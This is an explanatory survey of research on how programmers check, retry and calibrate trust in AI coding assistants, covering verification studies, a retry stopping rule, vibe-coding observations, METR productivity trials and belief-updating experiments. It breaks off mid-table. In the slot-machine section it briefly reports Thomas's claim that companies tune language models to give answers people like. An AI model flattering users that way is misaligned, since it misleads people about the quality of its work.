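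In acceleration mode, programmers relied on what the researchers call "pattern matching", a quick look for expected function names or structures such as loops. One programmer rejected a suggestion because it used a loop and he preferred recursion, in which a function calls itself. Another dismissed 16 lines after four seconds. In exploration mode, programmers spent longer checking, comparing several suggestions and running the code. Some trusted a suggestion more if the same function call appeared in many of the alternatives, but this is weak evidence because all the alternatives came from one model and could share a mistake.

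A glance works fairly well in acceleration mode because the programmer already has the right line in mind and only needs to see whether the suggestion matches. In the cost rule, *d* is high and *c* is tiny. Someone who asks an agent for a whole feature has no such line in mind, so a glance can confirm little beyond the result's general form. The two modes still usefully describe how people use suggestions, but the quick checks that suited acceleration mode don't carry over to long agent runs.

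Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that programmers using Copilot spent much of their time verifying its suggestions. Wu and colleagues put the share at about a fifth. For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 people, mostly recruited from software engineering courses, record a programming task and label what they were doing and intending at each point. Those with AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying results than those without it. The researchers put people who seldom or never used AI for programming in the group without it, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the tools.

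Early security research raised the worry that assistants make people overconfident. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment with 47 participants in which those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Other results were milder. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than those without. It also cites a 2023 study that repeated an earlier test of Copilot and found insecure code in 27.25% of suggestions, down from 36.54%. The risk evidently varies with the task and the tool, and all of these figures come from assistants older than those of 2026.

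Bappy and colleagues offer a different explanation for insecure code. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and watched 14 of them use Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks whose instructions did not mention security. At least 12 left security out of their first prompt (the paper gives both 12 and 14), and only two caught a security problem the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the profile code trusted the ID in the request. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack he hadn't considered.

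Several participants who left security out had just described the relevant risks in the interview, so ignorance does not fully explain the omission. They had not made security a requirement, so they had nothing to check the code's security against. The sample was small and no participant had more than five years of experience, so the finding that experience did not predict who caught the problems is weak evidence about developers with much longer careers.

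### What programmers say they check

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from surveys. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers who use agents, recruiting volunteers in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and the paid research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few that identified themselves as bots. The most common checks were comparing output with requirements and inspecting diffs, both much more common than automated tests. 21% of respondents relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

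The two most common checks depend mainly on careful reading, yet 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. Large changes were difficult to review for 55%, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Respondents seem to know the limits of their main check, but the survey doesn't show how often it missed faults.

Many developers who review code carefully are less careful with some of an agent's actions. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

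Scientists who program report checking code less formally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed written accounts from a 2025 survey, almost all from researchers in the United States. Each respondent described one recent task and how they judged the result. Of 506 usable accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output and 19.4% reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned a set of automated tests, and 2.0% a review by someone else.

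These figures may understate some checks, because the researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant automated tests, and respondents may not have mentioned everything they did. Scientific code can also be hard to check because scientists often write it to find an answer that nobody knows yet. A program that runs and draws a believable graph may still contain a mathematical mistake. To address this, some respondents compared the output with an earlier known result (7.5%) or worked through the calculation by hand (1.2%).

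Respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. If people knew how good their checks were, those who reported stronger checks should generally have been more confident. The finding therefore fits the suspicion that programmers rarely know *d*, though confidence ratings measure this only indirectly.

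Reviewers of pull requests say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. For AI-written changes, 65.0% said they ran or inspected tests to verify complicated logic, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. But only 23.8% said tests of the risky behaviour most often convinced them to approve an AI-written change (41.0% for human-written changes). Instead, 55.2% said they had to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves (28.5% for human-written changes). Treating tests as less conclusive is reasonable if the same agent may have written both the code and the tests.

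If reviewers could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change until the question was settled, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. To verify complicated logic, 20.5% said they partly rewrote it when it was AI-written, compared with 11.1% when it was human-written. Rewriting part of a change takes a lot of work, but it gives the reviewer an independent version to compare with the original.

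It is less clear whether reviewers really treat AI-written code more strictly. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labelling a revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether developers accepted it. Rahman and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students changed how they inspected and repaired code when they knew a language model had written it. Both experiments used smaller tasks than the pull requests in the survey, so they don't show that the respondents were wrong about themselves. But the survey relies on respondents' own accounts of what they usually do, and busy reviewers may skip checks they believe in.

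### How checking differs with experience

People with little programming background know that AI-generated code can be faulty, but they check it less consistently. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting an assistant and judging the result mainly by running it. They included 54 people with no formal programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups described the code similarly, as useful for prototypes but often flawed.

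About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only people who answered "never" had no training. People without training also agreed more strongly that they gave up on debugging because they could not understand the code. But every group, including professionals, tended to agree that they judged code by running it and seeing what happened, and that they left some of the checking to the AI.

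Programming practice may matter more than professional status. When Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Each step up the survey's scale of weekly hours spent coding without AI was associated with about 15% higher odds of checking more often (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). The lower end of that interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect, and the estimates for the three groups were too imprecise to rule out a real difference. Careful people may also prefer to write more code by hand, rather than becoming careful through practice.

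### Making a stronger check cheaper

People skip independent tests partly because writing them takes effort. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool meant to reduce that effort. TiCoder generates several versions of a function and some possible tests, and the user judges the tests before seeing any code. For the bill splitter, one test might check that 100 dollars split among three people gives three shares of 33.33. If the user rejects that test, the tool removes every version that gives those shares.

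TiCoder gives priority to questions that divide the versions evenly. To score a test, it counts the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger. If two of five versions pass a test and three fail, the score is 2/3, and either answer removes at least two versions. If all five pass, the score is zero, because the test can't distinguish between them.

The researchers tested this approach with 15 programmers from industry and academia. Each programmer did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each, and had to pick the correct function from those shown or say that none was correct. The ordinary assistant showed five functions, four of them wrong. One variant of TiCoder first asked whether two proposed tests should pass, and another asked the user to supply the expected outputs. Users who answered correctly then had three or four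 functions left to examine.

| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40% | 328 seconds | 45.5 |
| User judges proposed tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28.0 |
| User supplies expected outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 29.5 |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that supplying outputs helped people judge the code. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported mental load. The differences in time were not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest increase or decrease.

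The experiment probably shows the tool at its best. The researchers chose tests that would expose at least one wrong version, and a real assistant might not produce such tests. Participants also had fewer functions to choose from after using the tool, which by itself makes a correct choice more likely. In a separate simulation on two sets of Python problems, TiCoder increased the share of correct first suggestions by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the simulated user had access to a correct solution and never made a mistake.

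Real users made mistakes. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero, and a test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but when the tool asked people to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. After a wrong answer like that, the tool removes every correct function and leaves only faulty ones to choose from. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question when they aren't sure.

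## Deciding whether to retry, repair or write the code by hand

When a check reveals a fault, the programmer can ask the assistant to try again, repair the code herself, or discard it and write her own. The assistant's output varies, so a second try may succeed. But each failure is stronger evidence that the assistant can't do the task at all.

### A stopping rule

Suppose she wants the bill-splitting app to export a month of bills as a spreadsheet, which would take her 40 minutes to write by hand. Asking the assistant and checking the result takes 5 minutes. She believes the assistant can do half of such tasks, succeeding at those on half of its tries, and that it never succeeds at the rest, however often she asks. She can't tell beforehand which kind of task this is.

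A try takes 5 minutes and saves her 40 minutes of writing if it works, so it is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 5/40, or 12.5%. Out of 100 such tasks, the first try succeeds on 25, leaving 25 that the AI can still solve and 50 that it can't. The second try succeeds on half of those 25, which is 12.5 of the remaining 75, or 16.7%. The third succeeds on 6.25 of the remaining 62.5, or 10%, which is below the threshold, so she should stop after two failures and write the code herself.

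| Failures so far | Chance that the task is within reach | Chance that the next try works | Worth another try? | Average total time if she always stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | Yes | 40 minutes |
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% | Yes | 35 minutes |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | No | 33.8 minutes |
| 3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | No | 34.4 minutes |

If *a* is the share of tasks within reach and *s* is the chance of success on each try at those tasks, the chance that the next try works after *n* failures is

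*as*(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> / (*a*(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> + 1 − *a*).

One try too many adds little time, as the last column shows. But if she allowed six tries, the average would reach 40.2 minutes, slightly longer than if she ignored the assistant. With no limit, she would never finish half of the tasks. After two failures, the ten minutes she has already spent don't affect the calculation, because she can't get them back.

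With a more reliable assistant, it makes sense to stop retrying sooner. If the assistant succeeded on 90% of its tries at tasks it could do, the first try would have a 45% chance of working, but a second try after a failure would have only an 8% chance. Such an assistant seldom fails at a task it can do, so a single failure is strong evidence that it can't do the task.

Dividing tasks into two kinds is a simplification, but a plausible one. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks, there were many that an agent never solved and many that it solved only some of the time.

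### What a failed try can reveal

This calculation assumes that the programmer repeats the same request and learns from a failure only that it happened. Often she can learn more. Suppose the export file uses commas to separate its columns, and she notices that the broken rows all belong to restaurants with commas in their names. If adding this to her prompt raises the chance of success on tasks within reach from 50% to 80%, a third try has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of working, which is high enough to justify trying again.

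She might also conclude that the first two tries failed because her prompt left out something the assistant needed. In that case, they are poor evidence of what it can do with a complete prompt, so she can move her estimate of the chance that it can do the task back towards 50%.

Finding the cause can also make repair quicker. If she can fix the comma problem by hand in 10 minutes, a successful retry saves her only those 10 minutes, so retrying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. A third try with a 16% chance is worthwhile if she would otherwise have to start from scratch, but not if she can repair the code she already has.

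Retrying also makes a pass on a weak check less reliable. Suppose her check misses one wrong output in ten. On the first try, 25% of outputs are right and another 7.5% are wrong but pass, so about 77% of the outputs that pass are right. On the third try, 10% are right and 9% are wrong but pass, so only about 53% of the outputs that pass are right. If the AI can't do the task and she tries ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one wrong output will pass. After several failures, an output that passes therefore needs a stronger check than it would have needed on the first try.

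### Why people may keep trying

Some people send dozens of prompts about the same problem. One possible reason comes from research on reinforcement, a consequence, such as food or money, that makes an action more likely in future. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner set out the main patterns in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. The reward depends on the number of actions in a ratio schedule and on the time passed in an interval schedule, and both kinds can be fixed or variable. A pigeon on a fixed-ratio schedule might get grain after every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it might get grain after three pecks, then after twenty, with an average of ten. Variable-ratio schedules produce more persistent behaviour than fixed-ratio ones.

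Retrying with an assistant most resembles a variable-ratio schedule, because success depends on the number of tries rather than the time elapsed, and nobody can predict which try will work.

Extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour once the rewards stop. The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that a behaviour fades more slowly if it was rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1940s, according to *Affective–associative two-process theory*. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, reports that it occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

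Psychologists disagree about the cause. The discrimination explanation is that occasional rewards make it harder to notice when rewards have stopped. If every action used to earn a reward, one failure is a clear sign of change, but if only one action in four did, five failures in a row would happen about 24% of the time even if nothing had changed. A related explanation is that persistence depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. It takes four actions to miss four rewards if every action used to earn one, but about sixteen if only one in four did.

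In Abram Amsel's explanation, an animal that expects food and gets none becomes frustrated. If it carries on and then gets food, it learns to carry on when frustrated. An animal that always got food has had no chance to learn this. The sequential memory explanation doesn't require emotion. As *Avian Emotions* describes it, traces of the previous trial's outcome can act as a cue for the next response. Animals on partial reinforcement learn to respond after both reward and non-reward, so a run of failures disrupts them less.

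If a programmer keeps retrying because she can't tell that the task is out of reach, a clear sign that it is should stop her. If she has learned to respond to error messages by sending another prompt, because success has so often followed, she may continue even when she knows the odds are poor. The discrimination explanation is also close to the stopping rule, since people take longer to learn from failure when failure is common. A long run of retries therefore doesn't by itself show that occasional rewards have conditioned her to continue.

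In people, the effect is less consistent than its general statement suggests, because persistence after partial reinforcement seems to depend partly on the person. *Avoidance prone individuals self reporting behavioral inhibition exhibit facilitated acquisition* reports an experiment on eyeblink conditioning, in which people learn to blink at a signal that usually comes before something irritating, such as a puff of air to the eye. Three groups had different training, and everyone then got the signal alone 20 times. Blinking declined in all three groups, but people who described themselves as behaviourally inhibited, or wary by temperament, kept blinking longer. After the researchers adjusted for how often people were blinking at the end of training, this difference was statistically significant in the group that had got the signal alone on half of the training trials. But a blink is closer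 to a reflex than to a decision, so the experiment is weak evidence about how programmers choose whether to send another prompt.

*Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment by McComas and colleagues in which students clicked buttons on a screen for points that they could exchange for money. The points came at unpredictable times, but in larger amounts when the background was yellow than when it was green. Once the points stopped, two of the three students whose results counted kept clicking longer with the yellow background. Three students are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that the size of a reward may affect persistence as well as its regularity. A programmer may keep retrying because success would save her a whole afternoon, rather than because it is unpredictable.

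Extinction is also an imperfect model of her situation, because in the experiments the rewards stop altogether. An assistant that fails at one task may succeed at the next, so she has good reason to keep using it even if she should give up on it for the current task.

### Prompting and slot machines

In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Rachel Thomas (2026) compares prompting a coding agent with playing a slot machine. She starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in an activity. In his account, flow requires skill that matches the challenge and clear signs of how well one is doing. Gambling can be just as absorbing without meeting either condition, a state gambling researchers call "dark flow".

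Thomas describes a slot machine's "loss disguised as a win", in which a player bets 20 cents across many lines, gets 15 cents back and hears a celebratory sound despite losing 5 cents. She cites research in which such losses produced a physical reaction similar to that of a real win. She compares this to large amounts of AI-generated code that look like progress but contain hidden bugs or become too complex to change. Her main evidence is the developer Armin Ronacher's account of spending two months prompting excessively and building many tools he felt great about but hardly used. Thomas also argues that the choices an agent offers give people a false sense of control, and that companies tune language models to give answers people like.

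Retrying can take longer than writing the code by hand, even when it eventually produces correct code. If the spreadsheet export works on the tenth try, the programmer has spent 50 minutes on a job that would have taken 40 minutes by hand. She may well remember the task as a success for the assistant, because the last thing she sees is a working spreadsheet.

In other ways prompting is unlike playing a slot machine. Unlike a player, a programmer can improve the odds of the next try by describing the task better or dividing it into smaller parts. A player also loses money on average from the first spin, whereas the programmer's first two tries save her time on average. It would be a mistake for her to stop after one failure because retrying feels like gambling. She may also end up with software that people use for years, even if it took longer to produce than it should have. Thomas doesn't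 deny this, and writes that she finds AI useful and works with it every day.

Near misses also differ between slot machines and generated code. Getting two matching symbols out of three doesn't help a player predict the next spin. Code that passes nine of its ten tests may need only one more correction, and the failing test may show where. It is also uncertain whether near misses keep gamblers playing. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* tested pigeons and people by measuring how long they continued once rewards had stopped. Two well-known earlier experiments had found that near misses prolonged play, but the first two experiments in this study found no such effect.

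### What programmers do after failures

Thomas supports her comparison with argument and personal accounts, not data on retrying. Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observed retrying more directly in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*. They analysed 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding. Seven of these showed people building software, with 254 prompts in about 16 hours. They counted a prompt as "rolling the dice" if it repeated an earlier aim without adding information, for example by rewording the request or pasting in the same error message.

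The most extreme case was a coder with no formal training who sent 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages over about an hour. In almost five hours, this person never opened a file and spent more than half the time waiting for the assistant. A professional building a chat bot read the code and fixed it by hand when the assistant's debugging failed. Another professional kept returning to the same problems but added a new hypothesis or technical detail each time, so the researchers did not count this as "rolling the dice".

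The stopping rule makes the untrained coder's persistence easier to understand. Each prompt took about two minutes, and someone who can't write the code by hand doesn't have the 40-minute alternative. If the only other option were ten hours of learning to fix the problem, another try would be worth making even with a 0.33% chance of success (2 minutes divided by 600). Under the earlier assumptions about the assistant, the coder should still have stopped after eight failures. But that limit applies only if nothing changed between tries, and a new error message can be a sign of progress even to someone who doesn't understand it.

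Two of the seven coders repeated themselves in nearly 40% of their prompts, while the others typically did so in less than 20%. Chou and colleagues link this repetition to a weaker technical background and heavier reliance on AI. The link to reliance is partly circular, because they used the share of repeated prompts to identify heavy reliance. The link to background depends on very few people. One of the two frequent repeaters was a professional programmer working partly outside his usual field, and a coder with relevant experience but no formal training seldom repeated himself.

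People may also behave differently on camera. Sarkar and Drosos warn that creators of such videos perform for an audience, reacting enthusiastically and cheerfully explaining obvious failures. Experienced developers may not work this way, since those observed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) avoided pure vibe coding.

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, collected 518 accounts from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Of the 132 accounts about what vibe coding was like, 64% described quick success and absorption, and one source called the experience a "dopamine hit". Another 13% described repeated attempts to find a prompt that worked, with some projects taking dozens or even hundreds of rounds, and 11% described code that broke down or abandoned projects. These are shares of published accounts, and people are more likely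 to write about great successes or failures than about ordinary sessions.

None of this tests whether occasional success makes programmers retry for longer, and a short search found no controlled experiment or analysis of session logs that does. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources published up to September 2026 and still listed what happens over the course of a session among the topics needing research. So far, only analogy and testimony support the idea that intermittent reinforcement keeps people prompting.

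Researchers could test whether occasional success makes people persist for longer by giving them tasks that the assistant can't do. Beforehand, some participants would use an assistant that always succeeded, and others would use one that succeeded only occasionally. The researchers would then tell everyone the true odds of success and count how many uninformative prompts each person sent. If people who had seen only occasional success still persisted for longer, a reasonable difference in expectations would be a less likely explanation.

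Logs of real sessions could show how common long runs of retries are. *SWE-chat* (2026) used a language model to rate the success of sessions between users and coding agents. Researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that one of the most common problems was users interrupting the agent and leaving before it had produced anything useful. These users quit early rather than persisting too long, but low-rated sessions are a poor guide to which behavior is more common. A session that ends early is bound to get a low rating, and one that succeeds after thirty wasteful retries may be rated too highly to appear in the sample.

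### Misjudging the time

To apply the stopping rule, a programmer needs to know roughly how long a task takes with and without the assistant. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that studies AI's capabilities and risks, found that even experienced developers could misjudge this badly.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available.

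The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

For tasks with AI, their predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.64, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would save time. Someone with the same misconception would set her threshold for another try too low, because she would underestimate how long a try takes compared with writing the code by hand.

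Thomas cites this trial as evidence that people absorbed in prompting lose the ability to judge their productivity. The trial shows that the developers misjudged their time, but not that compulsive retrying was the reason. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. But in the recordings the researchers analysed, reviewing and cleaning up outputs took only about 9% of the time, and waiting for them 4%. Becker and colleagues found signs that other factors contributed, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, which could be a good reason to use it even if it takes longer.

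These results apply to tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (15% reduction to 9% increase) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Omitting such tasks would make AI look less helpful than it was. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026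 than a year before, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed.

It is harder to tell whether people have become better at judging the time they save. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times per person, but the researcher considered these an upper limit and thought the real gain in productivity was substantially smaller.

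A programmer can avoid some of this uncertainty by noting her start time and setting a maximum number of tries in advance. After the second failure, she can then check how long she has spent instead of relying on her impression of how things are going.

### Who gives up

Stopping too early is also a mistake, and beginners may be more likely to make it. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic looked separately at those that ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing or an annoyed user. Users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for users with more expertise. The comparison adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject, and whether the user worked in software.

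Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. This excludes people who gave up after twenty versions that didn't work, so the figures can't show whether novices retry too little or too much. The same person could send a string of uninformative prompts in one session and leave another before the agent had written anything. Leaving also isn't always a mistake. The task may have been out of reach, or the person may have finished it by hand or in a later session that the researchers couldn't link to the first.

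The more expert users also recovered from trouble more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 60% of those with novices still reached at least partial success, compared with about 80% of those with users rated intermediate or higher. When success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes, the share was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. If expertise caused this difference, it is a strong argument against the comparison with slot machines, because experience does not help a player recover from a bad spin.

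The way Anthropic measured expertise makes the cause uncertain. Claude rated each user from the transcript, based partly on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse. A capable person whose session went badly might therefore be rated a novice. Asking for tests may also raise a user's expertise rating and, once the tests pass, the chance of meeting the stricter standard of success, so the data can't separate the benefit of knowing the subject from the benefit of asking for checks.

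## Judging how far to rely on the assistant after a run of results

To decide whether to check or retry, the programmer needs to estimate how often the assistant is right, and she has to do this from her own results. Suppose the assistant has written 20 functions for her, all correct. She has to decide how closely to check the twenty-first and, if it is wrong, how much to change her opinion of the assistant.

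### How an ideal learner would update

Statisticians have a standard tool for this problem, the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the assistant has one fixed but unknown chance of getting any function right. The learner begins with a prior, meaning her opinion before she sees any results. The prior consists of a starting estimate, *p*<sub>0</sub>, and a number *S*, which is how many past results she thinks that estimate is worth. After *c* successes and *f* failures, her estimate of the chance that the next function is right is

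(*S* × *p*<sub>0</sub> + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Someone who considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely has a uniform prior. In the formula, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5 and *S* is 2, as if she had already seen one success and one failure. Twenty successes raise her estimate to 21/22, or 95.5%. If the next function fails, the estimate drops to 21/23, or 91.3%.

That failure lowers the estimate by about 4.2 percentage points, whereas another success would have raised it by only 0.2. Each result moves the estimate by the gap between the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and the current estimate, divided by *S* plus the number of results so far. Another success therefore changes the estimate little when the learner already expects success. The order of the results does not matter, so a failure on the first function followed by 20 successes also gives 91.3%.

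Two ideal learners can see the same results and still disagree, because they began with different priors.

| Starting estimate | Results it is worth (*S*) | After 20 successes | After a failure on the next function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 10 | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 90% | 20 | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| 90% | 200 | 90.9% | 90.5% |

The last row might describe a developer who has read the results of a large, relevant test of the assistant. She rightly reacts very little to a single failure.

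Twenty successes in a row are also weaker evidence than they feel. With the uniform prior, there is still an 11% chance that the assistant's true success rate is below 90%, and only a 51% chance that the next 20 functions will all be right.

The estimate affects how much checking makes sense. Take a ten-minute check that finds 60% of faults. After 20 successes, the learner puts the chance of a fault at 4.5%, so the check is worth doing if a missed fault would cause more than about six hours of work. After the failure, she puts it at 8.7%, and the threshold drops to a little over three hours. For payment code, where a missed fault might cause 40 hours of work, she should keep checking until she has seen about 142 successes in a row. She can therefore reasonably check less as successes accumulate, but she should cut back very slowly on code where a missed fault would cause a lot of work.

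### Where the model doesn't fit coding

The model assumes that every task is equally hard, but programming tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 19 of the 20 successful functions formatted dates and one rounded amounts of money. If the programmer counts them together, she will estimate a 95.5% chance that the next money function is right. If she counts money functions separately, her estimate will be 66.7%, based on a single success.

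The drawback of separate counts is that they leave her with very few results for each kind of task. The same assistant wrote all the functions, so its success with dates is probably some evidence of how well it handles money. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between the two figures, but she can't easily say where without knowing how closely the two skills are related.

Vendors also replace or update their models, which makes old results less relevant, so the programmer can give those results less weight. If she halves the weight of her 20 successes after an update, her estimate falls from 95.5% to 91.7%, and a failure on the next function lowers it to 84.6%. She should react more strongly to each new result because she has less relevant experience to rely on.

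The model also assumes that she sees every failure. If she counts silent failures as successes, even an ideal learner will overestimate how reliable the assistant is.

### How far people's beliefs move

Several experiments published in 2026 compared people with an ideal learner or measured how people learned from an AI's results, but none used programming tasks.

For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 240 adults in the United States through Prolific. Each person worked with a simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a one-day trip and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves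 or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

To measure how firmly each person held their starting opinion, which is *S* in the formula, the researchers asked them what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50%, and would move to 60% after a right answer or 40% after a wrong one, has an *S* of 4. Measuring *S* makes the standard fair, because it lets the researchers compare each person with an ideal learner who shares their starting opinion.

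On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as an ideal learner would have (a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06). Other ways of handling inconsistent answers to the two questions gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

Opinions also carried over from one task to the next. People who ended one task with a rating ten points higher began the next with a rating about three points higher, or about four in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, since an ideal learner would start afresh on an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because the participants could not have known that the AI's skill at grammar was unrelated to its skill at planning trips, and with a real assistant the two might well be related. But carry-over can clearly mislead. In this experiment, a person who moved from pictures to grammar went from an AI that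 was right 90% of the time to one that was right 30% of the time.

People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate and less often when they were more confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both factors, rating the AI's accuracy ten points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting it answer, while ten points more self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds. A programmer may therefore rely on an assistant for a task partly because she doubts her own ability, even without evidence that the assistant is good at it.

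Biswas and colleagues liken their participants' choice to accepting or ignoring a Copilot suggestion. The comparison fits line completion better than work with a coding agent, where a person can also edit the result or ask for another. The participants also learned the truth after every round, which programmers seldom do. Hidden failures therefore can't explain why the participants learned slowly.

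### Beliefs that don't move at all

An average of half the ideal step could mean that people react weakly to every result, or that they ignore most results and react fully to a few. To find out which, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*. The person's rating did not change in 67.3% of rounds, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. In the rounds where it changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the ideal of 1 (95% confidence interval 0.831 to 1.081).

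The second figure leaves out every round in which people didn't respond, including some in which they should have, so we can't conclude from it that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. But it does show that "people update half as much as they should" is a poor description of what happens from one round to the next.

A person can learn from a result without changing their rating. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 90% of the time and has an *S* of 10. On the tenth round, another right answer should raise their rating by half a point, which hardly anyone would bother to enter on a 100-point scale. But a wrong answer in the same round should lower it by 4.5 points, so rounding can't easily explain every unchanged rating. People were more likely to change their ratings when the result was further from what they expected.

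People whose ratings never moved were off by an average of 29.5 points at the beginning of a task and by the same amount at the end. Those whose ratings moved at least once began about as far off, at 30.5 points, but finished at 21.1. Biswas and colleagues found that none of general attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI or performance on the task clearly predicted which sequences of ratings stayed flat.

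If the same is true of programmers, two people who seem equally slow to learn may need different help. One may not notice that a failure is evidence about the assistant, while another may notice but change her opinion of it too little. The experiment had only ten rounds per task, too few to tell which kind of learner a particular person was.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Assistants often state how sure they are. For example, a coding agent may report that a bug is "fixed" or that a change "should work". Over time, the programmer can learn how reliable these statements are. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this kind of learning in *Learning to Trust*, with 200 people and a much simpler signal.

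Participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. In fact there were equal numbers of each colour, so they could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. After each of the 50 rounds, they found out whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence meant something different in each.

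| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched to its accuracy | 62% | 86% |
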